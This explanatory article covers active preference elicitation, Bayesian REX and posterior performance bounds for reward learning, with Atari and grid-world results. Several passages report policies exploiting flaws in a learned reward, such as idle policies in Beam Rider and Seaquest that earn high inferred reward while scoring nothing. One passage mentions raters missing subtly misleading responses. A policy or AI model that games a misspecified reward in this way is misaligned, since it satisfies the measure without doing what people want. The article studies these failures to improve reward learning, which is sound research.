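# Active preference elicitation for reward learning and the cost of recomputing posteriors

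## Learning a reward function from comparisons

Reward learning from comparisons is a way to find out what people want a machine to do. A person looks at two examples of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, an algorithm infers a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, and engineers then train the machine to score well on it. In active preference elicitation, the algorithm also uses earlier answers to choose which pairs to show next. Roboticists have used the approach to learn driving styles and arm movements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a central method for fitting language models to human preferences, relies on the same kind of question.

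### Why ask for comparisons

The alternative is to write the reward function by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its designers would have to express the goal in terms of sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly matches the goal will often reward behaviour they did not want.

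Learning from demonstrations avoids the need to write the reward as a formula. A person performs the task, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain what they did. This requires someone who can perform the task well, and for a drone or a robot arm with many joints there may be no such person. Stanford ILIAD, a robotics lab, gives the example in its post *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) of flying a drone along a set path as fast as possible, where even an expert pilot may not be close to optimal. Even a skilled demonstration may not show what the person wants. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) recall an earlier study of theirs in which people thought they wanted an autonomous car to drive as they did, but in fact wanted a more defensive one. An algorithm that copied their driving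 would have learned the wrong reward.

Few people could reliably score a robot's grasp on a scale from 0 to 10, as Stanford ILIAD points out. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also ran a test without human inconsistency, in which a program that knew the true reward supplied both kinds of label. Comparisons still worked much better on simulated robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the scores were hard to fit. On Atari video games, neither kind of label was consistently better. For language models, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one from scratch.

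A comparison gives less information than a demonstration because it shows only which of two stretches of behaviour a person prefers, while a demonstration supplies an action for every moment of the task. Bıyık (2022) warns in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a robot may therefore need an enormous number of comparisons. This is why researchers are interested in choosing the questions well.

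### Trajectories, policies and rewards

A trajectory is a recorded stretch of behaviour, such as one game played, one robot motion, or one language model response to a prompt. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Running a policy produces trajectories, called rollouts, which can differ between runs because both the policy and its environment involve chance.

Most of the methods discussed here assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, meaning quantities that a program can measure. For a simulated car, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, wrote four by hand: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding collisions. Write $\phi(s)$ for the list of feature values at one moment $s$, and $w$ for the list of weights. Adding up the features over a whole trajectory $\tau$ gives its feature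 totals $\Phi(\tau)$, and the return of the trajectory is

$$R_w(\tau) = w \cdot \Phi(\tau) = w_1\Phi_1(\tau) + w_2\Phi_2(\tau) + \dots$$

A policy's return is the average total reward over its rollouts, which equals $w$ times the policy's average feature totals. The features are known, so learning what a person wants reduces to learning the weights $w$.

A weighted sum of features is less restrictive than it looks, because a neural network can supply the features. In the language-model version that Liu and colleagues describe, the features come from the model's internal representation of the prompt and response (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B, an open model), and the reward puts a weight on each. But no set of weights can represent a preference about something the features leave out. Katz and colleagues measured that loss by adding one learned feature to their four. The enlarged model predicted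 choices better for 14 of their 15 drivers, with gains of 2 to 21 percent.

### From one answer to a posterior

People make mistakes, so one answer can't rule a set of weights in or out. The usual way to allow for error is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$ a logistic function of the difference in their returns:

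$$P(A \succ B \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R_w(A) - R_w(B))}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a difference of 0 gives a chance of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

The rationality coefficient, $\beta$, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the error rate approaches zero. It should be measured, and it depends on how the question is asked. In a small pilot, Basu and colleagues estimated an average $\beta$ of 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 when people also named the feature that had decided their choice. For a return difference of 1, these values correspond to about 83 percent and more than 99 percent correct choices. Some of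 the gain may have come from the pairs themselves, since the algorithm that asked the extra question picked pairs that differed in very few features. Christiano and colleagues corrected for errors differently, by assuming a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when the better option is obvious.

The second ingredient is a probability distribution over the weights. Before any answers it is called the prior, and after the answers so far have been taken into account, the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other. If the person gives answer $a$ to question $q$, then

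$$p(w \mid a, q) = \frac{P(a \mid w, q)\; p(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(a \mid w', q)\; p(w')}$$

The update multiplies the probability of each candidate $w$ by the probability of the observed answer under $w$, then rescales the results so they sum to one. The resulting posterior becomes the prior for the next answer. This procedure assumes that each answer depends only on the current question and the true weights, which is false if the rater gets tired or bored.

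The formula depends only on differences in return, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's return changes no answer, and neither does altering a weight whose feature takes the same value in both trajectories. Liu and colleagues state the general limit that comparisons can identify only those directions of the weights that affect reward differences. The running example below depends on this limit.

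Each answer can also convey at most one bit of information about the reward, because it has only two possible values (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*). One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. So $k$ answers can single out one candidate from at most $2^k$ equally likely ones, and telling a thousand reward functions apart takes at least ten answers, even if the person never errs.

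Real answers often carry far less information than the ceiling allows. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers a rater who doesn't notice the difference that matters, for example because one response is subtly misleading and checking it would take an hour. Such a rater picks either option with equal probability, so the answers are as unpredictable as possible but carry no information about the reward. Xing models this by multiplying the reward difference by an attention factor that varies from question to question. If the true difference is 1 and the chance of error must be at most 5 percent, Xing's lower bound on the number of answers needed to identify the better option is 4 when the attention factor is 1 and 325 when it is 0.1.

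Uneven attention can also distort the fitted reward. In an example of Xing's, the majority is right about every pair among three options, yet the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the second-best option first because raters noticed the gap between second and third far more readily than any other. To see whether this happens in practice, Xing examined 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the responses of language models. If each model had a single score, the strengths of preference (measured as log odds) would add up consistently around any loop of models. About 4.2 percent of their variation did not, against an average of 2.5 percent in simulations where Bradley-Terry held exactly. The departure is real but small, and pooling votes from many people and prompts could produce it without any lapse of attention. Bradley-Terry looks like a decent approximation for differences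 that people can see, but it deserves much less trust for differences that are hard to see.

### A game with two kinds of brick

The running example comes from an observation by Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They used a ranking of 12 mediocre demonstrations to infer a reward function for Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. None of the demonstrations reached the top layers of the wall, so the ranking left open the possibility that the player should hit only the lower bricks.

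A simplified version uses two features, the number of lower bricks hit and the number of upper bricks hit. Three candidate reward functions are equally likely at the start. All three give one point for a lower brick, but they differ in whether an upper brick is worth 1, 0 or −1 points. The demonstrations are D1, which hits one lower brick, and D2, which hits two. Neither hits an upper brick, so their feature totals are (1, 0) and (2, 0). Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the person prefers D2.

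| Weights (lower, upper) | Prior | Return of D1 | Return of D2 | Chance of preferring D2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 1/3 |
| (1, 0) | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 1/3 |
| (1, −1) | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 1/3 |

The difference between the two trajectories is (1, 0), so the upper weight is multiplied by zero. All three candidates therefore give the answer the same probability, 0.73, and after rescaling each is back at one third. The opposite answer would have had probability 0.27 under all three and would also have changed nothing. Repeating the question doesn't help, because the joint probability that ten people all prefer D2 is about 0.04 under every candidate. Each answer has an entropy of 0.84 bits, but it provides no information about which candidate is correct.

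That question matters when training a policy, because aiming for the upper bricks is a good plan under (1, 1), pointless under (1, 0) and harmful under (1, −1).

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that comparisons determine the best policy, though possibly not the reward function, if the person sees everything that happens and the Bradley-Terry choice probabilities are known for all pairs of trajectories. The example falls short of this ideal because of poor coverage, not because it uses comparisons. More data of the same sort won't help until the person is shown a trajectory that hits upper bricks. Even with perfect questions, one answer wouldn't be enough to pick out one of three equally likely candidates, since that takes 1.58 bits and a choice between two trajectories gives at most 1 bit.

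### The elicitation loop

Interactive methods differ in their details but share a cycle, and the rest of the subject follows its order:

1. Choose a question, that is, a pair of trajectories to show.
2. Get the person's answer.
3. Update the posterior by Bayes' rule.
4. Recompute the performance bound, a value that a policy's true return exceeds with a stated posterior probability, usually 95 percent.
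5. Ask again, or stop.

Some systems skip steps. Katz and colleagues, for instance, did not compute a bound. Their program sampled weights from the posterior and picked two samples that were both probable and far apart. For each sample, it computed a driving trajectory that scored well under those weights. It then showed both trajectories to the participant and updated the posterior with their answer. The program repeated this process 100 times with each participant.

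Researchers call such methods "active", but they use the word for two different practices. In selection by uncertainty, the algorithm scores possible questions by how useful their answers are expected to be, using a measure such as information gain, and selects the best one. In on-policy sampling, the trajectories shown are rollouts of the policy trained on the reward inferred so far. Bıyık and colleagues select questions from a pool of candidates that doesn't depend on any current policy. They contrast this with earlier work on robots handing objects to people, which took its trajectories from the current policy but did not try to pick the most informative ones.

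In the brick game, a pool that contains only D1 and D2 has no useful question for any selection rule to find. A policy trained on the inferred reward, however, might hit a few upper bricks while trying to hit the lower ones, and its rollouts would then give the person something new to judge. But with on-policy sampling, many pairs of rollouts will have an answer anyone could have predicted.

Selection by uncertainty can also use newly constructed trajectories instead of a pool of recordings. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program construct trajectories that obeyed the dynamics of a simulated car. The program searched for the pair whose answer would remove the largest volume from the remaining space of reward weights. In simulation, this method approached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions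 or didn't construct them. It relied on a short list of hand-made features, which kept the space of weights small enough to search.

Christiano and colleagues dropped the hand-made features in the same year. A deep network learned the reward for Atari games from the screen, and for simulated robots from their observations and actions, while a policy trained on that reward. Their system was active in both senses. It cut clips of one to two seconds from the current policy's behaviour, formed about ten times as many pairs as it needed, and sent people the pairs on which three separately trained reward networks disagreed most. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour to collect. Asking questions throughout training worked better than asking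 them only at the start.

Christiano and colleagues gave up the posterior and estimated uncertainty from disagreement among three networks. They call this measure crude, and it supplies no distribution from which to compute a 95 percent bound. Brown and colleagues later recovered a posterior with Bayesian REX, which learns features with a neural network, freezes them, and applies Bayes' rule only to the weights that combine them into a reward.

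## Building the first posterior and a performance bound

Bayesian REX (Brown et al., 2020) computes a posterior over reward functions from a handful of ranked recordings, then uses it to bound the performance of any policy. It doesn't select queries, but an interactive method needs a posterior before it can estimate which queries would be useful. Bayesian REX was the first method to produce a posterior and performance bounds for tasks as complex as playing video games from screen images.

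### Why demonstrations were too slow

The older approach, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, dates from a 2007 paper by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir. It also infers a posterior over reward functions, but its evidence is an expert's actions. It assumes that in state $s$ the expert takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

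Here $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the total reward the expert can expect after taking action $a$ and then acting optimally under the reward function $R$. The sum in the denominator runs over every action the expert could have taken, and $\beta$ is again the rationality coefficient.

Most of the computation goes into finding the best policy for each candidate reward function. The algorithm needs that policy to calculate how well the expert could have done after each action, including the ones the expert didn't take, and so how probable the expert's actions are under that candidate. The algorithm tries thousands of candidates, and each one requires solving a new control problem.

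A computer solves such a problem almost at once on a small grid, but an Atari game can take hours or even days, as Brown and Niekum (2019) point out in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*. They put the training time for a single posterior sample at more than ten hours, while Bayesian REX draws 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

A comparison differs because it records both the chosen trajectory and the rejected one, so the probability of the answer depends only on their two returns. A program can compute each return by adding up the reward along the recorded trajectory, without an optimal policy, a simulator or further play.

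Researchers still work on the demonstration-based version. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extended sampling to environments with continuous states, but reports that this takes a great deal of computation. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also tried variational inference, which avoids sampling by fitting a distribution of a fixed shape. The resulting uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing what to ask.

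### Training the features

Brown and colleagues tested their method on five Atari games. For each game they had 12 recordings of a partly trained program playing, ranked from worst to best by the true game score. Twelve recordings form 66 pairs, so the ranking supplied 66 comparisons, all correct and none judged by a human. The researchers masked the score on the screen, along with other giveaways such as the number of lives left, so the learning program never saw them.

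The figure of 66 overstates the evidence somewhat. Twelve items can be ordered in about 479 million ways, so a full ranking carries at most 29 bits, not 66. Bayesian REX multiplies the probabilities of the 66 answers as if each were a separate judgement, which can make the posterior narrower than the evidence justifies.

The first step is to train a neural network that converts the screen into features. Its input is a stack of four consecutive frames, so that it can detect movement, and its output is a list of 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$. The comparisons alone could train this network, but with so few of them it might latch onto accidents of the 12 recordings. Brown and colleagues therefore trained it on five tasks at once. Four are self-supervised, which means that the recordings themselves contain the right answers:

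- Given the features at two successive moments, predict the player's action in between. The features then have to register what the player controls.
- Given the features and an action, predict the features that follow. This adds information about short-term changes in the game.
- Given two moments from the same recording, predict how far apart they are, which calls for features that track long-term progress.
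- Reconstruct the original frames from the features, so that they keep something of everything on the screen.

The fifth task is to predict which of two recordings ranks higher. Every task except reconstruction uses just one layer of weights on top of the features, which encourages the network to store information in a form that a weighted sum can use.

The features picked up relevant events. In Breakout, breaking a brick often produced a small spike in them, and some features rose or fell steadily, tracking elapsed time. In Enduro, a racing game, some features increased when the player overtook a car and others decreased when a car overtook the player.

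To test the choice of tasks, Brown and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with only the ranking task and with only the self-supervised tasks. Each time they trained two policies, one on the average of the sampled reward functions and one on the most probable sample. The table gives the true score of the better policy.

| Game | Best demonstration | All five tasks | Ranking only | Self-supervised only |
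|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,870 | 4,276 | 180 |
| Breakout | 32 | 393 | 410 | 367 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 479 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 675 | 683 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,482 | 396 |

With all five tasks, even the weaker of the two policies beat the best demonstration in every game. The ranking task contributes most to performance, and the self-supervised tasks are a poor substitute for it in three of the five games. Adding them to the ranking task helped in three games and hurt in two.

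T-REX, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, fits a single reward function to the same rankings. Bayesian REX scored higher than T-REX in Beam Rider, Breakout and Space Invaders and lower in Enduro and Seaquest. So keeping a whole posterior doesn't seem to lower performance much, but it doesn't guarantee better play.

### Sampling the weights

After this training the network stays fixed. The program runs each recording through it once and stores the feature totals $\Phi(\tau)$. The evidence now consists of 12 lists of 64 numbers and the 66 answers. What remains unknown is $w$, now a list of 64 weights. For any candidate $w$, the probability of all the answers is a product of Bradley-Terry terms, one for each pair in which recording $j$ ranks above recording $i$:

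$$P(\text{answers} \mid w) = \prod_{(i,j)} \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(\tau_j)}}$$

With three candidates, as in the brick game, Bayes' rule takes three multiplications and a rescaling. With 64 continuous weights the candidates are infinitely many, so nobody can list them. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) gets round this with a random walk:

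1. Start from randomly chosen weights.
2. Propose new weights by adding a small random amount to each current one.
3. Multiply the probability of the answers by the prior, for the new weights and for the current ones, and divide the first product by the second.
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the new weights. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay put.
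5. Record the current weights and go back to step 2.

Over a long run, the share of time the walk spends in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. In the brick game, the observed answer has a probability of 0.73 under all three candidates, so the ratio between any two of these probabilities is 1. Every proposed move would succeed, and the walk would spend a third of its time at each candidate.

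Brown and colleagues ran the walk for 200,000 steps with $\beta = 1$. They discarded the first 5,000 steps, which still depend on the starting point, and kept every twentieth step after that because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. The remaining 9,750 weight vectors represent the posterior.

After every proposal, the program rescales the weights so that their squares sum to 1. Without a fixed scale, doubling all the weights would double every predicted return, and returns under different samples wouldn't be comparable. The prior excludes weights that give the worst demonstration a negative return and treats all others as equally likely. Brown and colleagues added this restriction so that the sampled rewards would be suitable for training a policy.

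The shortcut of treating the features as certain, and only the last layer of weights as unknown, has worked well. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of tracking uncertainty in neural reward models on 12 simulated control datasets with simulated answers. MCMC over the last layer predicted held-out answers about as well as the paper's new method, but took far longer to run.

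Language-model researchers use the same division of labour. *RewardUQ* (2026) tests a version in which a frozen language model supplies the features and a Gaussian approximation to the posterior replaces MCMC. This version ranked first in most settings when the frozen model had already been trained as a reward model. With a general-purpose model, it did worse than methods that also adjust the model's inner layers. The quality of the features limits how good a posterior over the last layer can be, and 12 recordings of a video game provide little data for learning features.

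### How many rankings match an expert

Because Bayesian REX doesn't use the information in an expert's actions, it might need far more data than the older approach. Brown and colleagues tested this on small grids, where it is feasible to solve a control problem for every sample. They generated 100 random 6-by-6 grids with four features each and measured the policy loss, which is the gap in true return between the best possible policy and the policy trained on the posterior's average reward.

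| Method and data | 2 trajectories | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random behaviour | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Older method, random behaviour | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal demonstrations ranked above random behaviour | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

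With two trajectories, the expert does much better than Bayesian REX, because two ranked trajectories yield only one comparison. By ten trajectories the gap has closed, even though Bayesian REX is learning from aimless trajectories that have only been ranked. Ten trajectories form 45 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of trajectories.

The older method can't learn from aimless wandering because it assumes the demonstrator was trying to do well. Brown and colleagues also gave 20 ranked trajectories to a variant that accepts "good" and "bad" labels. Its best loss was 0.843, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

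The last row shows the reverse problem. When all the demonstrations are optimal and the only comparisons rank each one above random behaviour, the loss levels off at 0.034. More comparisons of this kind do little to help distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour. The variety of the trajectories matters as well as their number, as it did with the two demonstrations in the brick game.

The grid results make the comparison method look better than it should in one respect. The ranking came from the true reward function, so it contained none of the mistakes a person would surely make when ranking 30 aimless walks.

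### From samples to a bound

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the weights come out of the average that defines a policy's return:

$$V_w(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\Phi_\pi$$

The vector $\Phi_\pi$ holds the policy's average feature totals, or "expected feature counts", which depend on how the policy behaves and not on the reward function. One set of rollouts is therefore enough to evaluate the policy under every reward function in the posterior. Brown and colleagues used 100 rollouts per policy.

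The sampled weight vectors form the rows of a matrix $W$, so the product $W\Phi_\pi$ lists the policy's return under each sample. The program sorts these returns and takes the 5th percentile, roughly the 488th lowest of 9,750 values, as the 95 percent performance bound. Finance has long used the same quantity, called the 0.05 value at risk, to describe how much a portfolio might lose.

In the brick game, the average of the three equally likely weight vectors is (1, 0). Suppose engineers train a policy M on that average. It aims for lower bricks, and since upper bricks seem to be worth nothing either way, it makes no effort to avoid them. Over many games it hits two lower and three upper bricks on average, so its expected feature counts are (2, 3). Its returns under the three candidates are

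$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 0\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5\\2\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The mean is 2. The bound is −1, because the candidate that makes upper bricks harmful has a probability of one third, which is above 5 percent.

Demonstration D2, with feature totals (2, 0), is worth 2 under all three candidates, so a player who always repeated it would have a mean of 2 and a bound of 2. M has the same mean but a bound of −1, because its value depends on something the comparisons didn't cover. Its bound will stay at −1 until the probability of the harmful candidate drops below 5 percent, so an answer that lowers that probability but leaves it above 5 percent would raise M's mean without changing its bound.

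The bound covers only uncertainty about the reward function. Because $\Phi_\pi$ is an average over rollouts, a policy that crashes once in 20 runs can still have a good bound if its average return is good. The bound also ignores any error in estimating $\Phi_\pi$ from 100 rollouts.

The 95 percent is a probability under the posterior. Brown and colleagues say their bounds are safe only if the pre-trained features are good, the preferences are accurate and the random walk explores the posterior quickly. If the features omit something the person cares about, or the walk never reaches some plausible weights, the calculation still returns a number, with no sign that anything is wrong.

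Collecting more answers doesn't necessarily make the bound more reliable. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which uses MCMC over linear reward weights to personalise language models, explains that as answers accumulate, such a posterior concentrates on the weights that predict them best. These are the person's true weights only if the assumed model of how people answer is correct. If that model is wrong, more answers can narrow the posterior around the wrong weights and make the bound look more secure than it is.

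There is also evidence that training steers policies towards such errors. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, mistaken answers and partly hidden states each made the learned reward more likely to be wrong. Policies trained on the wrong rewards moved away from the kind of behaviour in the training data, towards behaviour with high predicted reward but low true reward.

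### Bounds on loss

A return of −1 or 31.5 is hard to judge in isolation, since it may be close to the best anyone could do. An earlier kind of bound measures the distance from the best. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the loss of a policy $\pi$ under a reward function $R$ as

$$L(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R$$

where $V^*_R$ is the return of the best policy for $R$. They calculate this loss for every reward function sampled from the posterior and take a high percentile, such as the 95th, as an upper bound. Their motivating example is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If the bound on its loss is too high, the robot asks for more demonstrations before anyone lets it near a patient.

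Bounds on return and bounds on loss can give different answers about which policy is safer. Suppose a player in the brick game can only repeat D2 or follow M. If upper bricks are worth a point, M earns 5 and D2 earns 2, so choosing D2 loses 3. If upper bricks cost a point, D2 earns 2 and M earns −1, so choosing M loses 3. Each of these cases has a probability of one third, so both options have a loss bound of 3. A bound on loss counts a missed opportunity as heavily as a harm. D2 has the better bound on return, and it is presumably the kind of choice most people would want from the hospital robot.

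The loss bound also brings back the control problem, since computing $V^*_R$ requires finding the best policy for each sampled reward function. Using comparisons instead of demonstrations avoids this problem when calculating the posterior, but not when calculating the loss. This is a practical reason why Bayesian REX bounds the return instead.

The loss bounds work well when the problems are small enough. Brown and Niekum tested them on 200 random grids, using the policy from an existing learning algorithm. Their 95 percent bound exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. The bound held about 98 percent of the time. An earlier theoretical guarantee, which does not use a posterior, overshot by 143 with one demonstration and would have required 23,146 demonstrations to reduce that to 0.94.

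The algorithm received one 100-step recording of safe driving in a simulator and three policies to assess. The first policy avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the second stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. Their loss bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which ranks them correctly. A cruder bound, based only on how often each feature occurs, ranked the first policy last because its preference for the right lane made it look unlike the demonstration.

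Brown and Niekum also found that their bounds can fail when the reliability parameter $\beta$ is set too high. They had the simulated demonstrator act at random a fifth of the time but set $\beta$ to 50, which assumes a nearly perfect demonstrator. The algorithm therefore treated the random actions as deliberate, and the bounds often fell below the true loss. The bounds remained accurate for values of $\beta$ above 1 and up to 10. Bayesian REX also fixes $\beta$ in advance, so a bound computed from real people's answers depends on a guess about how reliable those people are.

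A percentile calculated from a finite sample is uncertain, so with 1,000 samples Brown and Niekum's earlier method would take the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th, the plain 95th percentile. Bayesian REX drops this correction and uses the plain percentile. With thousands of samples the difference is small, provided that the random walk has explored the posterior properly.

### Beam Rider and the policy that does nothing

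In Beam Rider, the player shoots at approaching enemy ships. Brown and colleagues trained a policy on the true score and saved it at four stages, from A, the weakest, to D, the strongest. They then used the posterior, which was based only on the 12 ranked recordings, to calculate the mean and the bound for each stage and for a policy that never presses a button.

| Policy | Predicted mean | Bound | True score | Length in steps |
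|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,372.6 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 | 1,412.8 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 | 2,389.9 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965.0 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0.0 | 99,994.0 |

The weights have an arbitrary scale, so the predicted returns are not in game points, but they can be compared with each other. Both the mean and the bound rank policies A to D correctly. This is limited evidence that the learned reward is accurate, because the better policies also survived longer, and a function that rewarded only survival time would have produced the same ranking.

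The idle policy distinguishes between the two explanations. It scores nothing but lasts until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. Its predicted mean is the highest of all, so anyone choosing by average reward would have picked it, but its bound is by far the lowest.

The idle policy's mean is about 0.001 per step, against 0.02 for policy D, and its bound is about −0.016 per step. The ranked recordings did not settle whether an idle step is worth slightly more or slightly less than nothing, and that small uncertainty became enormous over 100,000 steps. The prior may have contributed to the high mean, since it requires even the worst demonstration to have a non-negative return, which tends to make survival look valuable.

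In Enduro, one of the two policies trained on the posterior scored 497 in this test and the other only 134. A user without access to the score would have needed the bounds, 547.5 and 113.3 respectively, to tell which policy was better.

Simpler measures of uncertainty did less well overall. Brown and colleagues trained an ensemble of five reward networks and calculated the same percentile from their predictions. In Beam Rider, policy D's bound came out below policy A's. They also tried dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network. With dropout, the idle policy appeared both excellent and safe in Breakout and in Seaquest, a submarine game.

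### Human players, honest and otherwise

Programs at different stages of training all play in a similar style, so they are a fairly easy test. For a harder test, one of the researchers played Beam Rider in four ways, for 1,000 steps each. The player made a serious attempt in the "good" game and a poor one in the "bad" game. In the "pessimal" game, the player never shot and steered into enemy fire. In the "adversarial" game, the player moved and fired as if trying to win but deliberately missed.

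| Game | Predicted mean | Bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1,092 |
| Bad | 10.7 | 4.5 | 396 |
| Adversarial | 8.4 | 2.4 | 176 |
| Pessimal | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

All four games were the same length, so survival time can't explain their ranking. The adversarial game is the most informative because its movements and shots resemble real play. The inferred reward still ranked it below an honest but clumsy attempt, which suggests that the reward was related to hitting enemies and not only to moving and shooting. However, the bounds differed less than the scores. The bad game earned about a third of the good game's score, but its bound was more than three quarters of the good game's bound.

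The bounds also put four games of Enduro in a sensible order, with serious play at the top and deliberate ramming of other cars at the bottom. The results for Space Invaders were less reassuring. A player who hid behind a shelter and never fired scored 0 but got a bound of 39.0, while one who shot only some of the columns of aliens scored 315 but got 25.9. The player who hid had lasted longer, and when Brown and colleagues counted only the first 600 steps of each game, the three highest-scoring games moved to the top.

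The bound can also overrate a policy that was trained on the same reward used to judge it. In another Beam Rider test, again with games of equal length, such a policy got a bound of 38.1, while a policy trained on the true score got 19.5. Their actual scores were 649 and 2,135. Training had pushed the first policy towards behaviour that earns a high inferred reward, including behaviour rewarded by mistake, and the bound could only correct for mistakes that varied between samples.

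The idle policy in Seaquest exposed the same weakness. It scored zero, yet its bound was 842.5, while none of policies A to D had a bound above 25.4. Nearly all the sampled reward functions assigned a positive value to sitting still, so the 5th percentile was also high. None of the 12 recordings showed a player doing nothing for 100,000 steps, so the ranking provided no evidence that this was bad.

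## Asking about baseline and learned policies

One remedy for the error in Seaquest is to record an idle game, ask a person where it belongs in the ranking, and run the inference again. The same can be done for a newly trained policy, which may also behave unlike anything in the original recordings. Brown and colleagues tried both in Breakout.

### Two new recordings in Breakout

They first used the posterior from the 12 ranked demonstrations to evaluate six policies. Policies A to D came from successive stages of training on the true score, as in Beam Rider. The learned policy was trained on the most probable reward function in the posterior. The do-nothing policy never releases the ball, so play never starts.

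The researchers then added one recording of the learned policy, ranked above all 12 demonstrations, and one of the do-nothing policy, ranked below them all. They reran the random walk and reevaluated the same six policies.

| Policy | True score | Length in steps | Mean before | Bound before | Mean after | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 202.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 608.4 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
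| C | 27.7 | 849.3 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 1,020.8 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Learned | 401.0 | 8,780.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 7,000.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the new recordings, a cautious user choosing by the bound would have picked policy D over a policy that scored almost ten times as much. The bound also ranked the do-nothing policy above policy A, even though policy A hit something. After the new recordings, the bounds ranked all six policies in the order of their true scores.

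The demonstrations left the learned policy's value uncertain because they never reached the top layers of bricks, and some of the sampled reward functions penalised what the policy did there. The policy also played for 8,780 steps, so small differences between the reward functions at each step added up, as they did for the idle policy in Beam Rider.

The do-nothing policy revealed a different gap. Better players keep the ball alive for longer, and some of the learned features tracked elapsed time, so weights that simply rewarded elapsed time would have fitted the original ranking quite well. This probably explains the do-nothing policy's mean of 41.2. The two new recordings are both very long, but the player breaks bricks worth hundreds of points in one and breaks none in the other, so a reward function that mostly counts time can no longer explain the ranking.

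### What "two queries" means

Brown and colleagues describe the additions as two active queries, but adding two trajectories to the twelve demonstrations raises the number of possible comparisons from 66 to 91. Of the 25 new pairs, 12 compare the learned policy with a demonstration, 12 compare the do-nothing policy with a demonstration, and one compares the two policies with each other. Brown and colleagues do not report how many of these pairs they used in the calculation.

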